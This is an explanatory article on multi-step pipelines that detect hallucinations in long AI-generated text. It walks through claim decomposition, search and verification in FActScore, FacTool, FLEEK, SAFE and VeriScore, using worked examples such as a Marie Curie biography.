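# Multi-step pipelines for detecting hallucinations in long AI-generated text

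## What does a hallucination-detection pipeline do?

A hallucination-detection pipeline checks AI-generated text for false or unsupported statements. It splits the text into small statements, searches for evidence on each one, and compares the statement with the results. Several research groups published such pipelines in 2023, and most later ones follow the same steps in the same order. Some groups use them to measure how reliable a language model is over thousands of answers, while others build them to show readers which parts of a single answer to distrust.

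A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the chosen source. An unsupported statement counts even if it happens to be true. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argued that a checker should compare statements with a particular collection that its users trust, called the knowledge source, because sources often disagree with one another. They used the English Wikipedia. The result depends on how well the knowledge source is searched. Their human annotators marked the statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported because Arbore's own Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the page on *Românul* does.

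A claim is one statement that the pipeline extracts from the text to check. The evidence for a claim is the set of passages that the pipeline retrieves for it from the knowledge source. Another model, the verifier, compares the claim with the evidence and outputs a verdict, which is a label such as "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive".

Language models still hallucinate. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get a test question right, 59% of the time it had given a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an admission that it did not know, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). This rate varies widely between models, and was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). Both figures come from the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating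 and colleagues, 2025), which asks for short answers, such as a date or a name, and gives the models no search tools. A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong as a whole, but this doesn't work for an answer several paragraphs long.

### Why one label fails for a long answer

The biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT in 2023 averaged about eight sentences and 35 separate claims. If a single error makes the whole text false, nearly every text of that length will be false, and the label will carry almost no information. Even a better model that gets each claim right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would write a 35-claim biography without errors only about half the time.

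Labelling each sentence as true or false is imprecise because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In the same study, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did, so a single label would have been wrong about part of each one. Earlier researchers had tried two ways around this. Some added a label for partial support, but where "partial" begins is subjective, and annotators may disagree about it. Others counted a text as supported only if every part of it was. Min and colleagues point out that this rule gives a score of zero both to a biography with two thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth supported.

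Errors are also harder to see in a long text. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) point out that a checker that assesses a response as a whole can miss an isolated hallucination because the correct material around it dilutes the signal. Like Min and colleagues, they propose checking smaller pieces. The usual piece is the atomic fact, a short claim containing a single piece of information.

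Factual precision is the number of claims that the evidence supports divided by the number of claims checked. Min and colleagues' FActScore averages this fraction over a model's answers, excluding prompts that the model declined to answer. Precision doesn't account for omissions, so a model that writes only one safe sentence about a person's nationality can score 100%. Measuring how much of the expected information is missing requires a separate metric, factual recall.

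### The four stages, with an example

*JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as four steps in sequence: decomposition, query generation, evidence retrieval and verification. A made-up example answer to a question about Marie Curie's life shows what each step passes to the next.

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. Eight years later she received a second one, in Physics.

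**Decomposition** turns the generated text into a list of claims. Some systems also supply the user's question. Xu and colleagues do so because many answers, such as "In 1867", are incomplete without it. The Curie passage yields seven claims: two from the first sentence, three from the second and two from the third. Splitting the passage at the commas would not produce them, because "Eight years later she received a second one" doesn't name the person, the prize or the year, so it can't be checked on its own. The model that does the splitting has to take "Marie Curie" and "Nobel Prize" from the earlier sentences and add eight to 1903 to get the year.

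**Query generation** turns a claim into one or more queries for a search engine or database. In *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), a language model writes two queries for every claim to reduce the risk that a single search returns only pages that agree with the claim. Other systems skip this step and search for the claim itself or a few keywords from it. The wording matters for the last Curie claim. A search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prize Physics" would return many pages about her 1903 prize, which a verifier could mistake for confirmation. Searching for the field of her second prize would avoid assuming the answer.

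**Retrieval** uses the queries to find evidence. Xu and colleagues take the top ten snippets from Google, which are the few lines of each page shown in the search results. Fang and Mackenzie collect snippets from five search engines at once, using a program that runs on their own machine, and save the addresses so that a reader can open the pages.

**Verification** takes a claim and its evidence and returns a verdict. Fang and Mackenzie's verifier labels the claim factual or not factual and writes a short explanation. Xu and colleagues allow a third label, unverifiable, for claims that the evidence does not settle.

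If no stage makes a mistake, the seven claims fare as follows.

| Claim | Query | What the evidence states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Marie Curie birthplace | Born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Marie Curie date of birth | Born on 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Marie Curie 1903 Nobel Prize | A laureate in Physics that year | Supported |
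| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie. | 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics laureates | Henri Becquerel, Pierre Curie and Marie Curie | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Henri Becquerel. | Henri Becquerel 1903 Nobel Prize shared with | Pierre Curie and Marie Curie | Supported |
| Marie Curie received a second Nobel Prize in 1911. | Marie Curie second Nobel Prize year | 1911 | Supported |
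| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics. | Marie Curie second Nobel Prize field | Chemistry | Contradicted |

Six of the seven claims are correct, so factual precision is 6/7, or about 86%. The same passage scores two out of three if sentences are counted, because the last one contains an error, and it is false if judged as a whole. Only the claim-level result shows someone correcting the text that the date of the second prize is right and the field is wrong. The fraction depends on how the splitter divides the text. Separating the year of the 1903 prize from its field would have produced eight claims and a score of 7/8 for the same text.

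Precision gives every claim the same weight, so a text can score fairly well even if it gets the most important point wrong. Fang and Mackenzie demonstrate their system on an answer to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The answer said that Jupiter is less dense, then gave densities that show the opposite: 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. The pipeline extracted five claims and correctly flagged the first as not factual, but it gave the answer an overall score of 60%, even though the user had asked a yes-or-no question and got the wrong reply. The individual verdicts are therefore more useful to a reader than the total.

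### Checking against the web or against a document

In the Curie run, the pipeline could search the open web, but in many settings the relevant evidence is already at hand. For example, a company's support chatbot may retrieve passages from the company's policies and then write an answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. A checker then has to determine whether those passages support the answer. Researchers often call agreement with a given document *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*, a distinction that Oukelmoun and colleagues also use.

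To check an answer for faithfulness, the pipeline still splits it into claims and gives verdicts, but it compares the claims with a supplied document instead of search results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give the example of a chatbot that explains the rules of a free trial. Under the policy it was given, the trial lasts 14 days, only new users qualify, they must verify their identity, and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The chatbot's answer contains five claims. Its claims about the length of the trial and the extension match the policy. Its claims that the policy covers all users and that no verification is required contradict it. The fifth is a promise of priority email support, which the policy never mentions.

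The two kinds of checking can give different results for the fifth claim. The company may well offer priority support, and a web search might find a page that confirms it. Yu and colleagues still label the claim *baseless*, because they check claims only against the supplied text. They argue that subscription terms differ between plans and change over time, so whatever a model remembers or infers from elsewhere is a poor guide to what this customer will get. They are also stricter about the answer as a whole, flagging it if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

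Evidence can be hard to find even when the verifier has the document. A verifier that reads dozens of sentences at once can overlook a small contradiction, and one that reads only a short extract can miss support spread across the document. The second problem affected the claim about the extension, which combines three sentences of the policy. Yu and colleagues' verifier read the text two sentences at a time, so no extract contained all three, and the claim at first looked baseless. A second pass over the full text corrected the label. Oukelmoun and colleagues address the same difficulty by splitting the document five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, and comparing each claim with all the resulting pieces, at most 31.

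### Methods that use no outside evidence

Some detectors consult neither the web nor a document, which is an advantage where no good knowledge source exists. One family samples several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement. Xu and colleagues treat SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, as the classic example. This approach assumes that a model will tend to repeat facts it has learned, while details it makes up will vary between answers. A simpler variant asks the model to review its own answer. Another family uses signals from inside the model, such as the probability it assigned to each word.

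Comparing sampled answers can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model wrongly learned in training that both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in Physics, ten sampled answers may all repeat the error, and comparing them won't reveal it. Internal signals are often unavailable, because companies that sell access to their models usually keep the internals closed.

There is some direct evidence that looking things up helps. Fang and Mackenzie report that their pipeline, running on GPT-4, labelled 91% of claims correctly on a test of 50 question-and-answer pairs. Two versions of self-review, in which a language model judged the claims without searching, scored 77% and 80%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test is small, with about three claims per answer, and because they took the self-review figures from the earlier FacTool paper instead of rerunning those methods.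 Still, one would expect search to help, since a model reviewing its own answer has only the knowledge that produced the error.

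## How do FActScore, FacTool and FLEEK work?

FActScore, FacTool and FLEEK are three pipelines from 2023 with different purposes. FActScore rates a language model by checking the biographies it writes. FacTool checks individual answers, and works on code, arithmetic and academic references as well as prose. FLEEK highlights doubtful statements in a text and proposes corrections. All three ran on models that are long out of date, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the systems' scores are now mainly of historical interest. The designs have lasted better, and researchers still use versions of FActScore in 2026.

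### FActScore

FActScore is the name of a measure and also of the program that estimates it. The measure is factual precision averaged over a model's answers, and Min and colleagues define it in two steps. Let $y$ be an answer, $A_y$ the set of atomic facts in it and $C$ the knowledge source. The score of that one answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

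The bracketed term equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't, so $f(y)$ is the supported share of the answer. For a model $M$ and a set of prompts $X$, the FActScore is the average of these shares over the prompts that the model answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

Every answer counts equally, whatever its length. Suppose a model writes one biography with 1 of 2 facts supported and another with 36 of 40. The model's score is 70%, the average of 50% and 90%, even though 37 of its 42 facts (88%) are supported.

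The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies for this reason, since they consist mostly of specific statements about dates, jobs and places. Even so, pairs of annotators labelling the same facts disagreed on about 9% of them, and about 70% of the disagreements concerned facts that were debatable. One was whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page calls him one, for the metal detector, but Wikipedia also credits Alexander Graham Bell with inventing such a device decades earlier.

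It also assumes that all facts matter equally, so the score depends on how the splitter divides each sentence. The splitter's instructions include a worked example, a sentence stating that NASA selected Michael Collins in its third group of astronauts in 1963 and that he served as back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission. The example splits this sentence into eight facts. Five of them are increasingly long versions of one statement, starting with "Collins became an astronaut" and ending with one that includes NASA and the year. If the year were wrong, four of the five would still be correct, and the sentence would lose only an eighth of its score. Another fact leaves out "back-up" and so puts Collins in the crew of Gemini 7.

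The last assumption is that the knowledge source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Wikipedia comes close enough for biographies, though it occasionally contradicts itself. For example, it gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year the politician Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

To estimate the score automatically, the program cuts an answer into sentences and uses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to split each one into atomic facts. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes the code in more detail than the original paper. The instructions for splitting a sentence include the worked examples that most resemble it. The program then joins the person's name to each atomic fact and searches with that string, without a separate step for writing queries. It searches only the person's Wikipedia page, which it has divided into passages of up to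 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Finally, it gives a language model the five closest passages, followed by the fact, and asks whether the fact is true or false.

Restricting the search to one page prevents confusion with other people of the same name, and a fact that begins with "he" is still checked against the right person. But the method needs a text about one known subject with its own page, a limitation that Xu and colleagues also point out. It can also miss support from other sources. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir that Wikipedia didn't mention.

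### The human study behind FActScore

Before automating FActScore, Min and colleagues had people calculate it. They chose 183 biography subjects from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, spread evenly over 20 groups by region and by how well known they were. They asked three systems to write a biography of each subject. InstructGPT split the biographies into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

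| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | No | No | Yes |
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Score without irrelevant facts (calculated) | about 50 | about 65 | about 85 |

Scores were much lower for obscure people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the least known. Scores also fell towards the end of a biography for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that models tend to mention common information such as nationality first, and that early errors lead to later ones.

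PerplexityAI's score looks surprisingly low, because it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. The label "irrelevant" is part of the explanation. It applies to facts that stray from the subject, such as a sentence about an actor called William Estes in a biography of John Estes. It also applies to facts that elaborate on an unsupported claim. For example, one answer stated that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which Wikipedia did not support. The further fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show was therefore labelled irrelevant, although it was true.

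The published percentages match the published scores only if irrelevant facts are counted in the denominator, where they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. The last row of the table excludes them. PerplexityAI's score rises the most, by about 14 points, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. A low FActScore can therefore reflect irrelevant facts as well as made-up ones. PerplexityAI's citations didn't help distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones, since 36.0% of the former and 37.6% of the latter had a citation.

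### How researchers have reused FActScore

Checking the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues scored by hand would have cost $26,000, at $4 each. They used the program instead because its best settings had come within two points of the human scores. However, its results depend on the models inside it. Lage and Ostermann replaced the closed OpenAI models with open ones, using one for splitting and another for verdicts. For the same set of biographies, GPT-4's score dropped from 73.1 to 50.1 and ChatGPT's from 71.6 to 46.5, but the order of the ten models they compared did not change. FActScores can rank models that went through the same set-up, but they are little help in comparing the accuracy of models that went through different ones.

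Later versions use the same formula with different components. *It's All Training* (2026) uses the model DeepSeek-V3 both to split answers into facts and to check each fact against the subject's Wikipedia article. The subjects, such as the Roman general Scipio Africanus, come from a pool of about 52,000 articles. DeepSeek-V3 labels each fact supported, contradicted or inconclusive. This separates errors from facts that the article doesn't mention, although both lower the score in the same way.

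OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) keeps only FActScore's biography prompts. OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in each answer, then checks them in batches of ten by browsing the web. Unlike FActScore's verifier, it sees the original question and answer while checking. A chart published with the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gives an error rate of 1.0% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3. When the models had to answer from memory, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. These rates aren't comparable with the 42% error rate implied by ChatGPT's score of 58.3, because the 2023 annotators counted anything missing from Wikipedia against the model, whereas OpenAI's grader could search the whole web and could answer "unsure". For the o3 figures, the grader was also judging its own answers.

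### FacTool

Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) designed *FACTOOL* to work for any kind of generated content. It has five components: claim extraction, query generation, tool querying, evidence collection and agreement verification. Most other papers call the middle components retrieval. The components run in the same order for every task, but the definition of a claim and the tool that supplies the evidence change.

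For ordinary questions, ChatGPT reads the whole answer and lists its claims. The instructions are to keep each claim to about 15 words and use names instead of pronouns. The worked examples contain overlapping claims, as in FActScore. In one, a tennis report yields the claim that Tomas Berdych won a match 6-1, 6-4, and then the same claim with "on Saturday" added.

Unlike FActScore, FacTool then has a model write two search queries for every claim, with instructions to make them "skeptical". For the false claim that Bill Gates is the chief executive of Twitter, the example queries are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". Neither contains the name Bill Gates, so the search doesn't assume the answer. A commercial service returns Google's snippets, including the direct answers that Google sometimes shows above its results.

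The verifier, either ChatGPT or GPT-4, is given the claim and the snippets, writes out its reasoning and labels the claim true or false. If it labels the claim false, it also describes the error and suggests a correction. There is no label for insufficient evidence, so the verifier must label the claim true or false even when the search finds nothing useful.

FacTool's version for code treats the whole program as one claim. A model writes three test inputs and three solutions. FacTool runs every solution on every input, takes the most common output as correct, and compares it with the output of the program under test. In one task, the program had to count how often the digit 7 appears in the multiples of 11 or 13 below a given number. Below 100 there are three sevens, two in 77 and one in 78. The program under test counted numbers that contain a 7 and returned 2. All three of GPT-4's solutions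 returned 3, which exposed the mistake. The majority vote can fail when most of the solutions share a bug. When ChatGPT wrote them, two of the three had the same bug as the program, so FacTool passed it.

To check arithmetic, FacTool uses a model to turn each calculation in an answer into a line of Python, then runs it. This caught the claim that 23 × 4,319,216 is 99,305,768 (it is 99,341,968). FacTool doesn't check whether the calculation was the right one to do, so it missed the error in another answer. The problem asked for the price of several million glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price, but the answer multiplied the total number of glasses by $5.

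FacTool's clearest success was in checking citations. It treats a reference's title, year and list of authors as a claim, and looks up the title in Google Scholar. The title and year must match exactly, and a model checks that the authors named are among the real ones. Of 186 references that ChatGPT wrote in short literature reviews, 153 contained at least one error. FacTool running on GPT-4 classified 98% of the references correctly, compared with 45% for GPT-4 without tools, even when it was given three worked examples. FacTool caught every faulty reference but rejected three of the 33 genuine ones, a figure calculated from the published recall. Exact matching fails when a title is abbreviated. References are unusually easy to check, though, because the title can be used as the search query and a single catalogue holds the answer.

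### What FacTool's question-answering score means

Results were less clear on ordinary questions. Chern and colleagues collected 50 questions from sources such as Quora, had ChatGPT answer them and extracted 233 claims. They labelled 177 of the claims true and 56 false. FacTool with GPT-4 achieved an F1 score of 89.09.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is close to their ordinary average when the two are similar. In this test, recall is the share of true claims that the checker labels true, and precision is the share of claims labelled true that really are. (This precision measures the checker, whereas factual precision measures the text.) Because Chern and colleagues count true claims as the positive class, and three quarters of the claims were true, a checker earns a high score mainly by labelling claims true. A checker that labelled all 233 claims true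 would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 76% and an F1 of 86.3, which is higher than the scores of four of the six methods in the study.

The number of errors caught is more informative and can be calculated from the published figures. With GPT-4, FacTool's recall was 85.31%, so it passed 151 of the 177 true claims and wrongly flagged 26. Its precision was 93.21%, so it passed 162 claims in total, including 11 false ones, and caught the other 45 false claims. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods. "Self-check" means self-review without a search, with either three worked examples or none.

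| Method | F1 for true claims (published) | False claims caught, of 56 (calculated) | True claims wrongly flagged, of 177 (calculated) | F1 for false claims (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 89.1 | 45 | 26 | 71 |
| Self-check, GPT-4, three examples | 86.6 | 34 | 25 | 59 |
| Self-check, GPT-4, no examples | 85.0 | 30 | 27 | 53 |
| FacTool, ChatGPT | 81.3 | 43 | 47 | 59 |
| Self-check, ChatGPT, three examples | 80.2 | 18 | 33 | 34 |
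| Self-check, ChatGPT, no examples | 84.9 | 16 | 17 | 36 |

Searching helps GPT-4 more than the published scores suggest. FacTool caught 11 more false claims than the better self-check and raised only one more false alarm. But more than a third of its warnings (26 of 71) were mistaken.

Chern and colleagues report that self-checking without examples outperformed FacTool when both ran on ChatGPT. That is true of F1 for true claims, but FacTool caught more errors, missing 13 of the 56 false claims while self-checking missed 40. FacTool also raised nearly three times as many false alarms, which may be more acceptable to someone checking medical advice than to someone skimming a long report. With only 56 false claims in the test, small differences between methods mean little, but a gap of 27 is unlikely to be due to chance. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the same 233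 claims in a larger benchmark and scores checkers separately on true and false claims, which avoids the problem of judging them on true claims alone.

False alarms matter more when FacTool judges an answer as a whole, because a single flagged claim is enough to fail it. Of the 50 answers, 23 contained no false claims. By the same kind of calculation, FacTool with GPT-4 passed only 14 of those 23 and flagged 25 of the 27 answers with an error.

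Chern and colleagues also examined FacTool's failures and describe three causes. Sometimes the verifier misread the right evidence. For example, it accepted the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, even though the evidence included both planets' densities. In other cases the snippets seemed to conflict, such as two that gave Jupiter's density as 1.326 and 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, which differ only in rounding. Other claims were too vague to settle, such as that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies.

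ChatGPT made stranger mistakes as a verifier, including two that better search results would not have prevented. It rejected the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice on the grounds that the text did not mention that she was also the first Latina on the court. It also denied that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, while stating in the same explanation that a man in San Francisco had created it.

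Some of the human labels are also questionable. The annotators marked one claim false because it said the digital artwork *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* sold for $69 million, when the price was $69.3 million. FacTool flagged the claim, and Chern and colleagues count this as a success, but most readers would call the claim true. If many of the 56 false claims were like this one, the test would partly measure strictness about rounding.

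The FacTool paper also compares five chatbots on 60 prompts, using FacTool with GPT-4 to judge their claims. GPT-4 came first, with 75.6% of its claims judged correct after weighting by task, followed by ChatGPT with 68.6%. The open model Vicuna came last with 50.4%. FacTool's own errors cast some doubt on the absolute figures. In the labelled test, it judged 70% of the claims correct when 76% were true, so it may have underrated the chatbots on ordinary questions by several percentage points. The ranking is probably more reliable, although GPT-4 was judging its own claims.

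### FLEEK

FLEEK is a prototype for people who want to check a text themselves. *FLEEK* (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence stating that the United States is in North America and has 51 states. The tool gives each of these two statements its own verdict, colours it accordingly, and shows the evidence when the user clicks on it.

It divides the text into sentences and represents each fact as a triple, made up of a subject, a predicate and an object. "Taylor Swift is 30 years old" becomes what Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call a flat triple:

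> (Taylor Swift; age; 30 years old)

This form can't hold a fact with several details. "Taylor Swift moved to Nashville at the age of 14" includes both a place and an age. Split into two flat triples, it would lose the connection between them. FLEEK uses extended triples instead, one for each detail, which share an identifier for the event. The triple for the place is:

> (Taylor Swift; moved; move_ID; place; Nashville)

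The triple for her age starts with the same three parts but ends with "age" and "14".

For each triple, a language model then writes a question whose answer should be the object. FLEEK first has the model identify the object's type. In the triple (Taylor Swift; birthdate; 1989), the object is a year, so the question is "In which year was Taylor Swift born?" Asking "When was Taylor Swift born?" would likely return a full date, which doesn't match "1989" directly. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this method type-aware question generation.

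Extended triples also need context. A search for where Taylor Swift moved could correctly return any city she has ever moved to. In context-driven question generation, the model therefore also receives the other triple about the same event and generates the question "To which city did Taylor Swift move to at the age of 14?"

FLEEK sends each question to a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and to a web search engine. It consults the graph's answer first. If the graph returns a single value, such as a place of birth, FLEEK labels the claim "strongly supported" if the value agrees with it and "questionable" if it doesn't. If the graph returns nothing, or a list such as a person's several professions, FLEEK also uses up to five web passages. It then labels the claim "likely supported" if at least one answer supports it and "questionable" if none does.

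FLEEK compares an answer with the claim by replacing the original triple's object with the answer and asking a language model whether the new triple supports the original. For example, if the claim is that Taylor Swift is 30 and the answer to the question about her age is 33, the new triple is (Taylor Swift; age; 33), which doesn't support the claim.

The rule for web evidence is lenient, since one inaccurate page could earn a claim the label "likely supported" even if four other passages contradicted it. The rule for single values can be too strict, because an outdated entry in the graph, such as someone's age, determines the verdict without a web search.

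Min and colleagues had also tried checking facts through questions, and found that it worked worse than asking whether a fact was true or false. In one test on InstructGPT's biographies, the verifier's F1 fell from 78.9 to 65.3. For the supported fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and the retrieved answer was "Vice President". Both answers were correct, but they didn't match, so the fact was counted as unsupported. FLEEK's type step wouldn't prevent this error, since both answers are jobs. Its treatment of lists might, if the knowledge graph returned all of Oboh's occupations, including architect.

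In the last stage, a language model rewrites a sentence containing a questionable fact to agree with the evidence, without changing the other facts. For example, "Taylor Swift is 30 years old" becomes "Taylor Swift is 33 years old". If sources disagree, the user may see several possible revisions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged 72.7% of all revisions correct, and 87.5% of those prompted by a correct verdict.

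The FLEEK paper tests the system's verdicts on two sets of 50 items. The first contains GPT-3's answers to questions from WikiQA, a collection of questions answerable from Wikipedia. The second contains Wikipedia sentences, with one name in each replaced by another of the same type to create errors. With GPT-3, FLEEK reached an F1 of 82.0 on the answers and 84.5 on the altered sentences. With Vicuna, an open model about a fifth of the size, it reached 72.8 and 69.7.

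These F1 scores aren't directly comparable with FacTool's, so FLEEK's lower figures don't show that it was the weaker checker. FLEEK got credit only if it found the fact in the text, labeled it correctly and attached valid evidence, while FacTool started from claims already extracted and had to choose between two labels. FLEEK lost points mostly by missing facts. With GPT-3, its precision was 89% and 93%, but its recall was only 76% and 77%. About half of its errors arose while extracting triples.

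FLEEK flagged every questionable fact in GPT-3's answers, but a third of its warnings were wrong. In the altered sentences, it missed 31% of the questionable facts, and 12% of its warnings were wrong. A single annotator labelled both sets, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### The three designs compared

| | FActScore | FacTool (for questions) | FLEEK |
|---|---|---|---|
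| Purpose | Rate a model over many answers | Check one answer | Help a person check and correct a text |
| Unit of checking | Atomic fact | Claim of at most 15 words | Triple |
| Text the splitter reads | One sentence | The whole answer | One sentence |
| Query | The person's name and the fact itself | A question and a few keywords | A question about the triple's object |
| Knowledge source | The person's Wikipedia page | Google snippets | Knowledge graph, then the web |
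| Labels | Supported, not supported | True, false | Strongly supported, likely supported, questionable |
| Output | A percentage for the model | A verdict, explanation and correction for each claim | Highlighted text with evidence and a revised version |

Wang and colleagues argue that, despite such differences, most checkers share the same basic stages, and their software lets a user take each stage from a different system. In principle, FacTool's verifier could judge claims that another program had extracted. But the stages of the 2023 systems depend on one another more than this suggests. FActScore can leave "he" in a claim because it only searches one person's page, whereas a Google search for the same claim would have nothing to identify the person. FLEEK's questions likewise require a triple with a separate object to ask about.

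The three systems could handle the false claim from the Marie Curie example, that her second Nobel Prize was in Physics, differently. FActScore would search her Wikipedia page using her name and the claim, and would probably find the passage on her 1911 prize in Chemistry. FacTool might query Google about what her second Nobel Prize was for. FLEEK's result would depend on how it worded its question. If it asked which field her second prize was in, the knowledge graph could return only "Chemistry", and FLEEK would label the claim questionable. If the question left out "second", the graph could return both Physics and Chemistry, and FLEEK would wrongly label the claim "likely supported" because Physics matches it.

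The designs also differ in how many model calls and searches they need. For a biography with 35 claims, FacTool makes one call to a language model to extract the claims, 35 to write queries and 35 to reach verdicts, plus 70 web searches. FActScore makes about eight calls to split the sentences into claims and 35 to reach verdicts, and it searches a stored copy of Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues criticise FacTool for requiring a lot of computation, while Wang and colleagues praise it for returning results quickly. Both can be right, because a program can check many claims at the same time, which shortens the wait without reducing the number of calls.

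## What should count as a claim?

FActScore treats every piece of information in a text as a claim. This suits biographies, because most of the facts in them are true or false independently of one another. Min and colleagues found 4.4 such facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. Much of the content in explanations, advice and stories isn't factual, and some factual sentences no longer make their main point when a program splits them. Later pipelines therefore put more effort into deciding what to extract, and their criteria differ.

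### What goes wrong outside biographies

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examines the claims that SAFE, a successor to FActScore, extracted from eight kinds of text, including Reddit posts, stories and answers to history questions. Some were trivial ("3.2 is a number") or too vague to check ("All My Sons has key themes"). Others were opinions or personal experiences, such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which can't be verified with a search engine.

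Some claims also overlapped. SAFE extracted four claims from one remark about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The remark therefore counts four times in the score. If the house is a museum but the praise is unfounded, the remark still scores 50%.

Unverifiable claims can lower a score unfairly. Suppose an answer about skin care contains six correct facts and four pieces of advice. If a pipeline extracts all ten as claims and finds no evidence for the advice, the answer scores 60% even though nothing in it is false. Trivial claims can raise a score unfairly, because they are almost always true.

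Explanations pose a different problem, which better filtering can't solve. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A splitter could extract two shorter claims, that he won and that he has this reputation. Evidence might support both without showing that the victory contributed to the reputation, which is the sentence's main claim. A sentence about the precedent set by Andrew Johnson's impeachment is similarly hard to shorten without losing what the precedent was.

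Claims from explanations tend to be longer than claims from biographies. Song and colleagues compared 200 claims from FActScore's biographies with 200 they extracted from GPT-4's answers to requests for simple explanations. The biography claims averaged 7 words and the explanation claims 12, with the longest at 25. Long claims are harder to verify because a search result may mention each part of the claim but not the connection between them.

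### SAFE: extract, revise and filter

Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 to check answers on many topics against Google instead of one Wikipedia page. According to Song and colleagues, it prepares claims in three steps. A model first extracts them using FActScore's instructions, with only a short task description added, so the worked examples still come from biographies. The model then replaces vague references in each claim, such as the "his" in "his notable film credits", with names that Google can search for. Finally, the model decides whether each claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE discards those that aren't.

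SAFE then searches for evidence on each remaining claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, reproduced this step for their own experiments. A model writes a query, reads the results and refines the query, using up to five queries in total. The verdict is based on the top three results for each query.

The relevance filter is the weakest of the three steps. It is meant to remove stray statements, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower, but Song and colleagues never saw a model make one. When they ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, or about 23, and 58% of those were relevant. One question asked for examples of especially beautiful castles, and SAFE removed the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example. The other removals were tautologies, such as "Castello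 Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all, so the first step should not have produced them.

Revising and filtering also make SAFE slow, because each step requires a model call for every claim. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues applied SAFE to 38 topics but measured its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, the kind of text its instructions already suited.

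### VeriScore: one event or state at a time

Song and colleagues' alternative, VeriScore, extracts only what they call verifiable claims. Such a claim must "describe a single *event* or *state*" and include the modifiers needed to identify it, such as a time or place. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993. A state is a lasting condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. FActScore would split the NVIDIA example into several facts, but VeriScore keeps the year and place in one claim. It instructs the model to skip advice, fiction and opinions.

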